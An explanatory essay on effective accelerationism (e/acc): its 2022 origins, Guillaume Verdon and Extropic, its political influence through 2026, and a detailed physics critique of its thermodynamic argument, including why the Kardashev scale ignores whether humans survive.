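# Effective accelerationism: its thermodynamic creed and its stance on human replacement

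## What is effective accelerationism, and who speaks for it?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "e-ack"), is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible, and they distrust most proposals to slow it down. The founders added an argument from physics to Silicon Valley's decades-old free-market optimism. They hold that the laws of thermodynamics favour ever more intelligence and energy use, and that people should help this along. Some of them also think that intelligence need not stay in biological bodies, and critics have therefore accused e/acc of wanting machines to replace people.

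### Origins

The founders met in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms on the platform now called X. One of them went by Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In a March 2023 Space, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled a handful of anonymous account holders who talked about "the meaning of life and where this is all going". He said they bonded over mocking effective altruists and people who work on AI safety.

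In May 2022, four people using the usernames @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle published a newsletter that is the earliest known statement of e/acc. The launch tweet, which Nadia Asparouhova quotes in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, presented the idea as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several readers asked in reply, with an expletive, what e/acc was. Beff Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious post. In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a more serious text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which set out the argument from physics point by point.

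E/acc stayed small for its first year. In *The Automation Race*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose remembered it as mainly bored tech workers who gathered online late at night to discuss philosophy and complain about the fear of AI. By November 2023, hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open", under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". The musician Grimes, who D.J.ed the party, had criticized the movement's rhetoric earlier that year. Asparouhova reports that in a Twitter Space in March 2023, Grimes warned the founders that their way of talking was frightening people and would bring on the regulation they opposed.

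### Guillaume Verdon and Extropic

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, then 31, who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Analysts at the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver helped the magazine by comparing recordings of the two voices, and found a match. Forbes defended the disclosure as being in the public interest. Pirate Wires (2023), a sympathetic outlet, objected the next day that the reporter had named Verdon against his wishes and had interviewed him under "extreme emotional duress". The identification is not in dispute, as Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his own name within a day and has since given interviews under both names.

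The longest recent interview is *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of the Manifold podcast, in which Verdon explained why he had wanted a pseudonym. He was working at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, on things he still cannot discuss, and he felt watched. He chose a name that would make people guess he worked at Amazon. He also wanted strangers to judge his ideas without first asking about his employer or status.

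Verdon also told Manifold that Twitter's ranking system rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushed opinion on any question towards two extremes. He therefore took the position opposite to the prevailing one, whatever his own view, and played what he called an "instrumental character". Careful posts took him a long time to write and few people read them, whereas he could send a hundred short ones in a day. By his own account, his tweets are a poor guide even to his own views, so his longer texts and interviews deserve more weight.

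Verdon runs Extropic, a start-up that designs hardware for AI. He founded it at about the time he wrote the July 2022 text. An ordinary chip spends energy forcing each transistor into a definite 0 or 1 and overcoming the random jitter of its electrons. Extropic's approach, which engineers call thermodynamic computing, uses that jitter as a source of random samples, which many AI methods need in great numbers. Verdon expects a market for it because, as he told Manifold, there are only so many nuclear reactors one can build to power today's AI processors. He conceded at the same time that he is biased. Faster AI development would raise demand for the equipment he sells, and any law that slowed development would affect his customers.

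### The quarrel with effective altruism

The name plays on "effective altruism", a movement that Toby Ord and William MacAskill started at Oxford in the 2000s. As New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* recounts, its followers use evidence and expected-value calculations to decide where a donation does the most good, and mosquito nets against malaria were an early favourite. Many of them later came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and they put money and careers into preventing it. The "accelerationism" in the name comes from an older school of thought whose central figure is the British philosopher Nick Land.

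E/acc's adherents call opponents who fear that AI will end in catastrophe "doomers" and those who want to slow technology down "decels", short for "decelerationists". Both words are insults, and people use them so loosely that the same label can cover a researcher who tests AI systems for faults, a senator drafting a bill and an environmentalist who wants a smaller economy. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who had Verdon on his podcast, presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

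The quarrel reached a wider audience in 2023. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, and in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over a thousand people signed initially, many of them AI researchers. Asparouhova thinks e/acc's adherents were really reacting to technologists like these, who had lost faith in their own work. In her view, e/acc appealed well beyond AI because it pushed back against a decade of public suspicion of the tech industry. Verdon had made a similar point in a Twitter Space that Roose quotes. He said his friends built powerful technologies and the world told them they were bad people, and he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

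The two camps differ over money as well as risk. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Beff Jezos called charity a waste because, unlike a company, a charity does not sustain itself and grow. He advised readers to invest in start-ups instead. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that both sides exaggerate their differences. On a five-foot map of ideologies, Torres writes, they would sit about an inch apart, and both about three feet from the people who study the harms AI does now. The comparison concerns their visions of the far future, which Torres finds more or less identical. Two groups that want the same distant future can still disagree about whether to pause on the way there.

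### What the endorsements amounted to

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the most prominent endorser. He joined the founders' Twitter Spaces, put "e/acc" in his profile, and in October 2023 listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay praising growth and markets. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also declared his support. Others whom Asparouhova lists as interested are Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied to one of Beff Jezos's tweets with "you cannot out-accelerate me", which Roose took as a joke.

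Some of these people endorsed e/acc just by adding it to their display names, which takes no effort and doesn't commit them to a theory of thermodynamics. Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the e/acc and effective altruism labels both give people an easy way to pass for "a deep-thinking do-gooder". Andreessen did more than add a label, but his firm has also invested in dozens of AI companies, so he would have had reason to resist regulation even without e/acc. The endorsements do show how far e/acc had spread. Within eighteen months of the first newsletter, some of the best-connected investors in California had adopted the label, and in December 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against the attitude behind it.

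### From the 2024 election to late 2026

New Humanist reported during the 2024 US presidential campaign that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and Elon Musk were using their money and influence to support Donald Trump. After Trump won, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and one of them, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, used the phrase "effective accelerationism" in doing so. Verdon was by then a public figure himself. Reason's interview with him that December, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), included the question of whether AI needs a Second Amendment, by analogy with the American right to bear arms.

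In July 2026, Verdon claimed victory: "we won, right? At least for now." He meant that e/acc had balanced opinion enough to prevent over-regulation, and he called the administration "more or less fair on AI", though he added that the pendulum might be swinging back. It is hard to say how much credit he deserves. The investors who backed Trump had commercial motives that predate e/acc, and nobody has shown that any particular decision would have been different without the memes.

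In September 2026 the German journalist Jannis Brühl wrote in *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* that the idea of AI endangering humanity's existence had become mainstream, and he credited effective altruism with the change. As an example he cited Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just told CBS that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Effective altruists had meanwhile acquired a more powerful enemy than e/acc in the Trump White House. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, traces their open feud to a post in which the Department of Defense demanded "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Verdon's side can take comfort from that, but officials may dislike effective altruists for many reasons without having any view on e/acc's thermodynamic claims.

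*Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, still counts e/acc among the most influential ideologies of the age and still associates it with Verdon. The term now seems to be mostly a name for one end of the debate about AI, and many people near that end would not apply it to themselves.

### Who can speak for it

E/acc has no membership, no governing body and no agreed doctrine. According to Studio Dirt, it "calls itself a leaderless movement", with Verdon as its most recognisable figure. People join by calling themselves e/accs. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes how its writer looked for reasons not to do so, found none, and adopted the name. For him, e/acc is "really about" everything that people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists, an older techno-utopian forum, including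 nanotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space.

The founders have not settled the doctrine either. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists, which implies that other parts do not. Roose describes a movement that wants no guardrails on AI, but Bayeslord has publicly complained about people who say that e/acc opposes work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. There are also no good figures on what followers think. Asparouhova mentions a Twitter poll in which self-described adherents split about evenly between left and right, but it was informal and covered only their politics.

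So Verdon's statements are good evidence of what he thinks, at least when he is out of character, but weak evidence of what others who use the tag think. A programmer who added it in 2023 because he was tired of hearing that his job was dangerous may never have read a founding text.

Most of what one can know about the creed in its founders' own words comes from two sources. The July 2022 text is a list of what its authors call "quickly put together" notes, running from the origin of life through capitalism to AI. It credits an earlier post by a writer called Swarthy. Verdon says he wrote the text with Bayeslord in his last two weeks of holiday before his company began. It is short and blunt, and many of its points are more asserted than argued.

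The Manifold interview came four years later. Its host, Steve Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, recorded it in Berkeley for a documentary called *Machine God*. Verdon speaks for himself at length and answers objections that the 2022 notes pass over. But Hsu largely agrees with him and seldom presses him, and the published transcript contains errors, such as "Basedlord" for Bayeslord. Verdon also says that he once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance with central authority is necessary, so statements from 2022 may not reflect his views in 2026.

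### Three terms

Both sources draw on two ideas from physics. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's observable state. If ten coins start heads up in a box and the box is shaken, they almost always end up mixed, because only one arrangement gives ten heads while 252 give five heads and five tails. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is $S = k \ln W$, where $W$ is the number of arrangements and $k$ is a constant. In an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, entropy does not fall on average. Ten coins will come up all heads again about once in 1,024 shakes, but the equivalent wait for the molecules in a room is far longer than the age of the universe.

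Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A charged phone battery holds plenty. As the phone runs, it turns that energy into faint warmth in the air. The energy still exists, but it can no longer power a phone. For a system at constant temperature and volume, free energy is $F = U - TS$, where $U$ is the total energy, $T$ the temperature and $S$ the entropy.

The third term, human control, is political. It means people's ability to correct, restrict or shut down an AI system, and it matters which people have that ability. With a smart thermostat, for example, the household can override the setting or pull the device off the wall, the manufacturer can change its software remotely, and the state can order a recall. These powers are separate, so someone who resents the manufacturer's remote access may still strongly want the household to keep its off switch.

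## What does its thermodynamic argument say?

Some of the founders' 2022 notes are out of order, so their argument is easier to follow in numbered steps.

### The argument of 2022

Without the asides, the argument of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* runs as follows.

1. When an outside energy source drives matter, the matter rearranges itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Futures that contain such matter are exponentially more probable than futures that don't.
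2. Life began in this way. Living things copy themselves because many copies use up free energy faster than a few, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. It lets a living thing notice patterns in its surroundings that help it to get resources.
4. Companies, states and other groups are larger organisms of the same kind, and they compete for resources too.
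5. In a capitalist economy, resources go to the groups that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
6. The whole process tends towards a limit, the "technocapital singularity".
7. People should help the process to speed up and should not try to slow it down.

The physics is all in the first premise. The founders take it from Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into forms that absorb and dissipate energy well, a hypothesis known as dissipative adaptation. A pan of oil roughly illustrates how a flow of energy can produce order. On low heat the oil sits still, but on higher heat it circulates in regular cells, which carry heat upwards faster than still oil can. The word "exponentially" comes from a result that the odds of a process running forwards rather than backwards rise exponentially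 with the entropy it gives off. Whether England's work supports the conclusions the founders draw from it is a separate question.

On this account, evolution and intelligence differ mostly in speed. Bacteria may need thousands of generations to evolve a way of digesting a new sugar, whereas a crow can learn to open a rubbish bag in an afternoon. The founders add that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, as "a simple phase transition", like water turning to ice. They tell readers not to worry about creating "zombie" intelligences, which would feel nothing, because these would lose out to conscious ones. The main argument doesn't depend on these claims about consciousness.

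Steps 1 to 6 describe the world, while step 7 is a claim about what people should do. The founders make this shift in the middle of a sentence, where they write that one goal of e/acc is "to not only acknowledge the existence" of the principle but also to help accelerate it. A person can acknowledge a principle without wanting to help it, and none of the first six steps includes a claim that the outcome is good. The founders do write slightly earlier that hierarchies "should" keep adapting, but only as advice on how a hierarchy can capture the most resources. They speak of following the "will of the universe" only after the shift.

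The founders also change a key word. In the first premise, matter turns free energy into *entropy*, but when they state e/acc's aim, civilisation turns free energy into *utility*. They don't define utility, which in economics usually means how well something satisfies people's preferences. A country that burned all its oil in open pits would produce roughly as much entropy as one that used it to run its hospitals, since nearly all the energy ends up as warmth in the air either way, but it would get much less utility. So the aim includes something that isn't part of the physics in the first premise.

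### Capitalism as intelligence, and where it leads

Suppose a run of hot summers raises demand for electricity in some region. The price goes up, a company builds a solar farm with bank loans, and a rival that bet on cool weather goes bankrupt. Nobody needed to understand the whole economy, yet the economy found and used a new source of energy. The founders think this is the same sort of thing a brain does when it notices food and sends the body towards it. A footnote credits Nick Land with stressing the idea in his original text on accelerationism, which Turing Church notes is also in Land's collection *Fanged Noumena*.

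Verdon put the claim more strongly in 2026, when he told Manifold that capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He described a company as already a mixture of computers, humans and processes. He said money gives these very different parts a common ledger, and trade turns their self-interest into "emergent altruism".

The founders' preference for markets over planning rests partly on a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness in a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. For a population of lineages that each grow at a fixed rate $r$, the relation is

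$$\frac{d\bar{r}}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The founders apply Fisher's theorem to the economy. If half of an industry's capital is in firms that grow by 2% a year and half is in firms that grow by 4%, the average growth rate is 3% and the variance is 0.0001. The average then rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over more of the industry. If the two rates are instead 0% and 6%, the average is still 3% but rises nine times as fast. The founders conclude that regulation which makes firms more alike slows progress. Fisher was writing about organisms, and the founders leave open whether his theorem carries over to an economy.

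They also doubt that a planner could replace the market. Information gets lost as it moves up a hierarchy, and even a government that watched everything would have to reduce what it saw to models simple enough for a human to understand. The central authority that Verdon now accepts would be limited for the same reason. Since only a few bits of information can reach the top, he said, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example was the US Federal Reserve, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies.

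The founders say very little about the technocapital singularity itself. "Technocapital" treats technology and capital as a single process in which profits fund machines that generate more profits. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. The founders call the technocapital singularity the "asymptotic limit" of adaptation, but they don't say which quantity is growing or how fast. If a quantity $x$ grows at a rate proportional to its size, $dx/dt = ax$, it grows exponentially and is still finite at every date. If it grows at a rate proportional to its square, $dx/dt = ax^2$, it reaches infinity at time $t = 1/(ax_0)$, where $x_0$ is its starting value. Only the second equation gives a singularity in the strict sense. Since the founders give neither equation, the phrase is best read as a picture of runaway growth.

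Verdon has since argued against taking the picture literally. He told Manifold that what people call the singularity is a "coordinate singularity", a point where the system of measurement fails but the thing being measured does not. Longitude, for instance, has no value at the North Pole, but the ice there is ordinary. His own example is the edge of a black hole, which looks singular to someone hovering outside and smooth to someone falling in. He thinks human-level AI looks like an edge because people measure intelligence by their own abilities, and that machines will pass it without a sudden break.

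### The version of 2026

In the Manifold interview, Verdon starts from persistence, a system's ability to go on existing, and no longer talks about turning free energy into entropy. He says any lifelike system has to capture free energy to maintain itself, and because its surroundings keep changing, it also has to predict them or something unexpected will destroy it. Better prediction takes more intelligence and complexity. A smarter system can then capture energy it couldn't reach before, which it uses to maintain itself, grow and get smarter still.

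He gives nuclear fusion as an example of energy that people know about but can't yet exploit. To explain why more intelligence would help, he describes discovery as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. If $N$ minds work in parallel and each averages $\lambda$ major ideas a year, they should produce about $N\lambda$ a year, and running more artificial minds would raise $N$. For example, a thousand researchers who each have one such idea per decade would have about a hundred a year, and ten thousand would have about a thousand.

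Verdon also connects knowledge to free energy, which he describes as "energy minus entropy", saying the value of knowledge "pops out of this". He presumably has in mind the known result that someone who knows which half of a box a gas molecule is in can use that knowledge to extract up to $kT \ln 2$ of work, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. The amount is tiny, but the result means that a better-informed system can get more work out of the same surroundings.

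For the link between persistence and energy, Verdon relies on Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist. Friston's free energy principle holds that systems such as brains stay stable by reducing the gap between what they predict and what they sense. Alignment Forum's *free energy principle* notes that people have since applied it to everything from single cells to whole societies. The name is confusing here, because Friston's free energy is not the kind in a charged battery. If $s$ is what an agent senses, $x$ is the hidden state of the world and $q(x)$ is the agent's guess about that state, then

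$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid s)\big] - \ln p(s).$$

The first term measures how far the guess is from the best guess the evidence allows. The second is the surprise, which is large when the agent senses something improbable. A person who expects to be warm and feels cold can lower $F$ by revising the expectation or by putting on a coat. Varpula and colleagues (2025), in *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems*, distinguish Friston's free energy from physical free energy. Lowering Friston's brings an agent into unsurprising states, while lowering physical free energy brings a system closer to thermal equilibrium, which for a living thing means death.

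Verdon can therefore consistently want civilisation to *maximise* the free energy it captures while citing a theory in which agents *minimise* free energy. But he does need to explain how the two are connected. He told Manifold that they are "correlated" and referred listeners to Friston's work for the details. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes Friston's principle as starting from the observation that many natural systems consume energy to keep themselves intact. That observation links persistence to using some energy, whereas Verdon's argument requires a link between persistence and using more and more of it.

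He also ties progress to "the generalized second law of thermodynamics", without saying which law he means. In cosmology, the phrase means that the total entropy of the universe's horizon and the matter inside it never falls. *Dynamical constraints on variable vacuum energy in Brans-Dicke theory* uses it in that sense, and so might Verdon, who worked on black holes early in his career.

That 2026 paper applies the law to model universes whose vacuum energy changes over time. *Geometry of restricted information* (2026) uses the same phrase for a result in quantum thermodynamics that broadens the classical inequality relating heat to entropy. Verdon may just mean the results about forward and backward processes that the 2022 text relies on. Physicists sometimes say these results generalise the second law.

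The step from description to instruction also comes in a different place. Verdon now presents e/acc as an account of "what is good, what is moral from first principles", and as a replacement for hedonic utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. He argues that pain is a rough signal that one's survival is at risk and pleasure a rough signal of the opposite, so he would rather aim at persistence directly. This is the step to instruction, because a person could accept his account of what pain is for and still think that pain is what matters. He also gives a more practical reason with the slogan "accelerate or die", meaning that those who don't adapt will lose out to those who do. That is advice for people who want to last, whatever they think of the universe's tendencies.

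Verdon told Manifold that he had teamed up with people from Friston's circle and hoped to publish his ideas in peer-reviewed papers. He is the last author of *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, August 2026), but that paper is about Extropic's hardware. It shows how to translate a program that involves chance, such as a simulation of financial markets, into instructions for the company's chips. One of its nine authors, Dalton Sakthivadivel, also wrote a 2023 paper with Friston, which LessWrong's *free energy principle* lists, so he may be one of the collaborators Verdon meant. The interview is still the main source for the newer argument.

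### Are the two versions equivalent?

Capturing free energy and producing entropy overlap a good deal. A system in a steady state must give off as much energy as it takes in, so the two go together in the long run. An adult at rest uses about 100 watts, which at a room temperature of about 300 kelvin adds roughly a third of a joule per kelvin to the entropy of the surroundings every second. The 2022 text also mentions persistence in its first note, where matter extracts energy for its own "preservation and replication", so Verdon has given more prominence to an idea that was already there.

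But the two versions rank things differently. The 2022 text calls it "more optimal" to turn free energy into entropy faster. A forest fire does better than the forest by that standard, because it releases in a day the energy the trees took decades to store, though the forest does better if the standard is persistence. A dormant bacterial spore is a harder case for the 2026 version, since it can last for many years on almost no energy. Verdon would judge how sophisticated a life form is by both how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts, but he doesn't say how to weigh the two. His standard therefore doesn't settle whether a frugal civilisation that survives for a million years ranks above a lavish one that burns out after a thousand.

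The reasoning behind them also differs. In 2022 the founders appealed to a law about which futures are probable. Verdon's 2026 argument is closer to natural selection. He argues that things that fail to maintain themselves disappear, so the things that remain are good at lasting, and he says he is trying to "generalize Darwinian selection to all of matter". Proof that nature does not generally favor producing entropy would refute the first premise of the 2022 argument but leave most of the 2026 one intact. The 2026 argument would still need evidence that the longest-lasting systems are the ones that capture the most energy, and the spore suggests that they often aren't.

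### The Kardashev scale

Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964. A Type I civilisation commands the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the usual round figures of about $10^{16}$ watts for Type I and $10^{26}$ watts for Type II. Astronomers use the scale to consider which kinds of signal to look for from other worlds, and Gray (2021) discusses it in relation to that search in *How Far Can Civilization Go*.

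The gaps between the types are enormous, so the American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a formula that fills them in:

$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10},$$

where $P$ is power in watts. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives $K \approx 0.73$. *How to Get to Tomorrow*, an essay on energy and war, puts the figure at 0.728. Ten times the power always adds 0.1, so getting from 0.73 to Type I would take about 500 times as much power as people use today.

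Verdon also uses the scale to guide personal decisions. He advises people to "follow the Kardashev gradient", which means doing whatever they can that would raise the number most. He says he left a secure career in quantum computing for this reason, expecting to have more effect by making AI use less energy.

His own example shows that $K$ leaves out something he cares about. He told Manifold that the "ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, which is its power multiplied by the intelligence it obtains per watt. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* does a similar calculation. It multiplies total power $P$ by the share $f$ that goes to thinking and the number of operations per joule $\eta$, then divides by the processing rate of one human brain, $C_{\text{brain}}$, to get the number of brain-equivalents, $Pf\eta / C_{\text{brain}}$. Verdon hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence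 per watt, and Amico and colleagues cite simulations in which hardware like Extropic's does some AI tasks with a ten-thousandth, or even a millionth, of the energy that graphics chips need. If Verdon succeeded and the world then cut its power use to a tenth, with the same share going to thinking, total machine intelligence would be a thousand times greater, but $K$ would be 0.1 lower.

Humans don't appear in the formula either. Hsu, the interviewer, imagined aliens who visit the solar system and find that its inhabitants have captured half the energy of their sun, perhaps with machines whose brains are nothing like ours. Half the sun's output is about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ watts, or $K \approx 2.03$. He asked whether this fairly described what e/accs want. Verdon answered "Yeah, totally", and added that it doesn't mean people have to leave their own brains behind.

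Verdon added that qualification himself, and the scale doesn't include it. Total power is $P = P_h + P_m$, where $P_h$ is the power that serves people and $P_m$ is the power that serves machines. The formula uses only the sum. $K$ is about 0.73 for a world of eight billion people who use $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts to heat their homes, travel and cook, and also for a world with no people where automatic factories use the same power to build more factories. Even if we counted the energy that human bodies burn, about 100 watts each, eight billion people would account for $8 \times 10^{11}$ watts, or 4% of the total. If they all died and the machines kept running on the other 96%, $K$ would fall by less than 0.002.

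## Does the physics support the argument?

The founders' first premise is that futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy are exponentially more probable. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* derives this from "the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That phrase merges two results from the late 1990s, one by Christopher Jarzynski and one by Gavin Crooks, which physicists call fluctuation theorems. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium. Both fluctuation theorems are sound, but the premise may not follow from them.

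### The Crooks relation

Take a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folded back on itself like a hairpin. An experimenter attaches its ends to tiny beads, pulls the beads apart until the hairpin opens, then brings them together so that it refolds. Water molecules jostle the strand all the while, so each pull takes a slightly different amount of work. Crooks showed how the two halves of such an experiment are related in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. Written in terms of work, the relation is

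$$\frac{P_F(W)}{P_R(-W)} = \exp\left[\frac{W - \Delta F}{kT}\right].$$

$W$ is the work done on the system, and $P_F(W)$ is the probability that a forward run takes that much work. $P_R(-W)$ is the probability that a reverse run, with the same steps in the opposite order, gives the same amount back. $\Delta F$ is the free energy difference between the two end states. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains that this difference equals the work a perfectly reversible process would need. So $W - \Delta F$ is the wasted work, and dividing it by the temperature $T$ gives the entropy produced. $kT$ is the typical energy of a thermal jostle, about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

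Suppose the hairpin's $\Delta F$ is $60\,kT$ and one pull takes $65\,kT$. The waste is $5\,kT$, so a pull that takes $65\,kT$ is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as a refolding that returns $65\,kT$. At $60\,kT$ the two probabilities are equal, so the plotted curves for pulling and refolding cross at $\Delta F$. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, experimenters used this crossing to measure the folding energies of real RNA, including in runs that wasted up to about $50\,kT$. They confirmed the relation both near equilibrium and far from it.

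Jarzynski's result follows if one averages over many forward runs:

$$\left\langle e^{-W/kT} \right\rangle = e^{-\Delta F/kT}.$$

It implies that the average work can't be less than $\Delta F$, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. A single pull can, by chance, take less work than $\Delta F$.

The exponential becomes enormous for anything larger than a molecule. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of e/acc's physics, gives the example of a billiard shot. A 170-gram ball moving at 3 metres per second carries about 0.77 joules, or $1.9 \times 10^{20}\,kT$. Once friction has turned that energy into heat in the cloth, the odds against the cloth returning it and sending the ball back are about $e^{1.9 \times 10^{20}}$ to one.

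The Crooks relation does give an exponential preference, but only for a process over its own reversal. A dropped egg is far more likely to break than a broken egg is to reassemble itself, but we can't infer from this whether the cook will drop the egg or boil it. The founders' premise requires a comparison between different futures, such as dropping and boiling, which the Crooks relation alone doesn't provide.

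### What a copy costs

Jeremy England, the physicist whom the founders cite, first applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose a population grows because each member makes copies at a rate $g$ and decays at a rate $\delta$. In a short time $dt$, the chance that one replicator becomes two is $g\,dt$, and the chance that the new copy turns back into its ingredients is $\delta\,dt$. Copying and un-copying are a process and its reversal, so the entropy produced limits the ratio of their probabilities. The bound in England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) is

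$$\frac{Q}{kT} + \Delta S_{\text{int}} \geq \ln\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $Q$ is the heat released in making one copy and $\Delta S_{\text{int}}$ is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of $k$. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the underlying relation from different assumptions. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, judged that England's argument rests on "credible physical principles".

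If a replicator copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it decays, the left-hand side must be at least $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. With no change in internal entropy, each copy must therefore release at least $6.9\,kT$ of heat. Suppose the replicator wastes energy and releases $20\,kT$. The bound would then permit a ratio as high as $e^{20}$, about 485 million, but the replicator would still copy itself only 1,000 times as fast as it decays. Extra heat raises the limit on the ratio but not necessarily the ratio itself, because the heat could come from a faster copying mechanism or from a leak.

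England's own examples concern whether replicators have enough energy to copy themselves. In a preprint of the paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he considered an RNA molecule that laboratory researchers had evolved to copy itself in an hour. RNA of this kind takes about four years to fall apart, which puts the minimum heat released in copying at about 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction supplies about 10. DNA's greater durability, about 30 million years under similar conditions, would raise the minimum to 16, so a DNA molecule couldn't copy itself at that speed by that reaction. England noted that this fits with earlier arguments that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

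He also applied the bound to the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to MIT News, it releases at most about six times the minimum heat the bound allows. That would make it impressively efficient, which would be surprising if natural processes favored wasting energy.

Kolchinsky (2024) has since disputed the bound itself. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, he accepts the general physics but objects to the meaning of $\delta$. The derivation needs the rate at which a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients that formed it. Suppose a molecule X turns an ingredient A into another X through the reaction $X + A \rightarrow 2X$. The exact reverse requires two X molecules to meet. With $n$ molecules present, the rate of copying is proportional to $n$, while the rate of the reverse reaction is proportional to $n^2$. The reverse reaction therefore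 has no fixed rate per molecule, although the formula treats $\delta$ as one.

Real replicators usually decay by a route other than copying in reverse. A bacterium dies and leaves debris, and doesn't turn back into broth and oxygen. Biologists can measure a fixed death rate per cell, but the heat of copying puts no limit on that rate. England had assumed that true reversal is always slower than ordinary decay. Kolchinsky points out that, with enough of the by-product pyrophosphate, RNA can run its copying reaction backwards in as little as a minute per nucleotide, whereas England's figure for ordinary decay was four years.

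The minimum for *E. coli* depends heavily on the choice of decay rate. England used the chance that every peptide bond in a cell would break within one generation, which he put at about $e^{-6.7 \times 10^{10}}$. Kolchinsky used the rate at which the bacteria actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. This lowers the minimum entropy production to $7.6\,kT$, while a dividing cell actually produces about $3.3 \times 10^{11}$ in the same units, about 43 billion times more. A single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, supplies more than $7.6\,kT$, so the limit is too low to help biologists work out how fast bacteria can grow.

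Kolchinsky's argument looks right to me as a matter of chemistry, but e/acc's case doesn't depend on who wins.

England argues that copying must release a minimum amount of heat. Kolchinsky argues that even this minimum has no general link to how fast things grow and die. Neither view supports the founders' claim that it is "more optimal" for living things to use up free energy faster.

### Dissipative adaptation

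England's later work comes closer to what the founders need, because it does compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside force pushes it about. They asked which of two outcomes, A or B, is likelier after a given time. With some simplifying assumptions, their answer is

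$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{R(A)}{R(B)} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value for A minus the value for B.

$\Omega$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disorder has an advantage, as it does in a shaken box of coins. $R$ is the probability that the system would return to its starting point in the same time. A higher $R$ makes the outcome likelier because a low barrier is easier to cross in both directions. $R$ therefore represents kinetics, the barriers and reaction rates along the way. $\Psi$ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of $kT$, and $\Phi$ is a penalty for heat that varies a lot from one run to the next.

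If A and B are equally disordered, equally accessible and equally reliable, the one that releases more heat is more likely. An extra $5\,kT$ of heat makes it 148 times as likely. This is the closest England's work comes to the founders' phrase "exponentially favors", and it holds only when everything else is equal.

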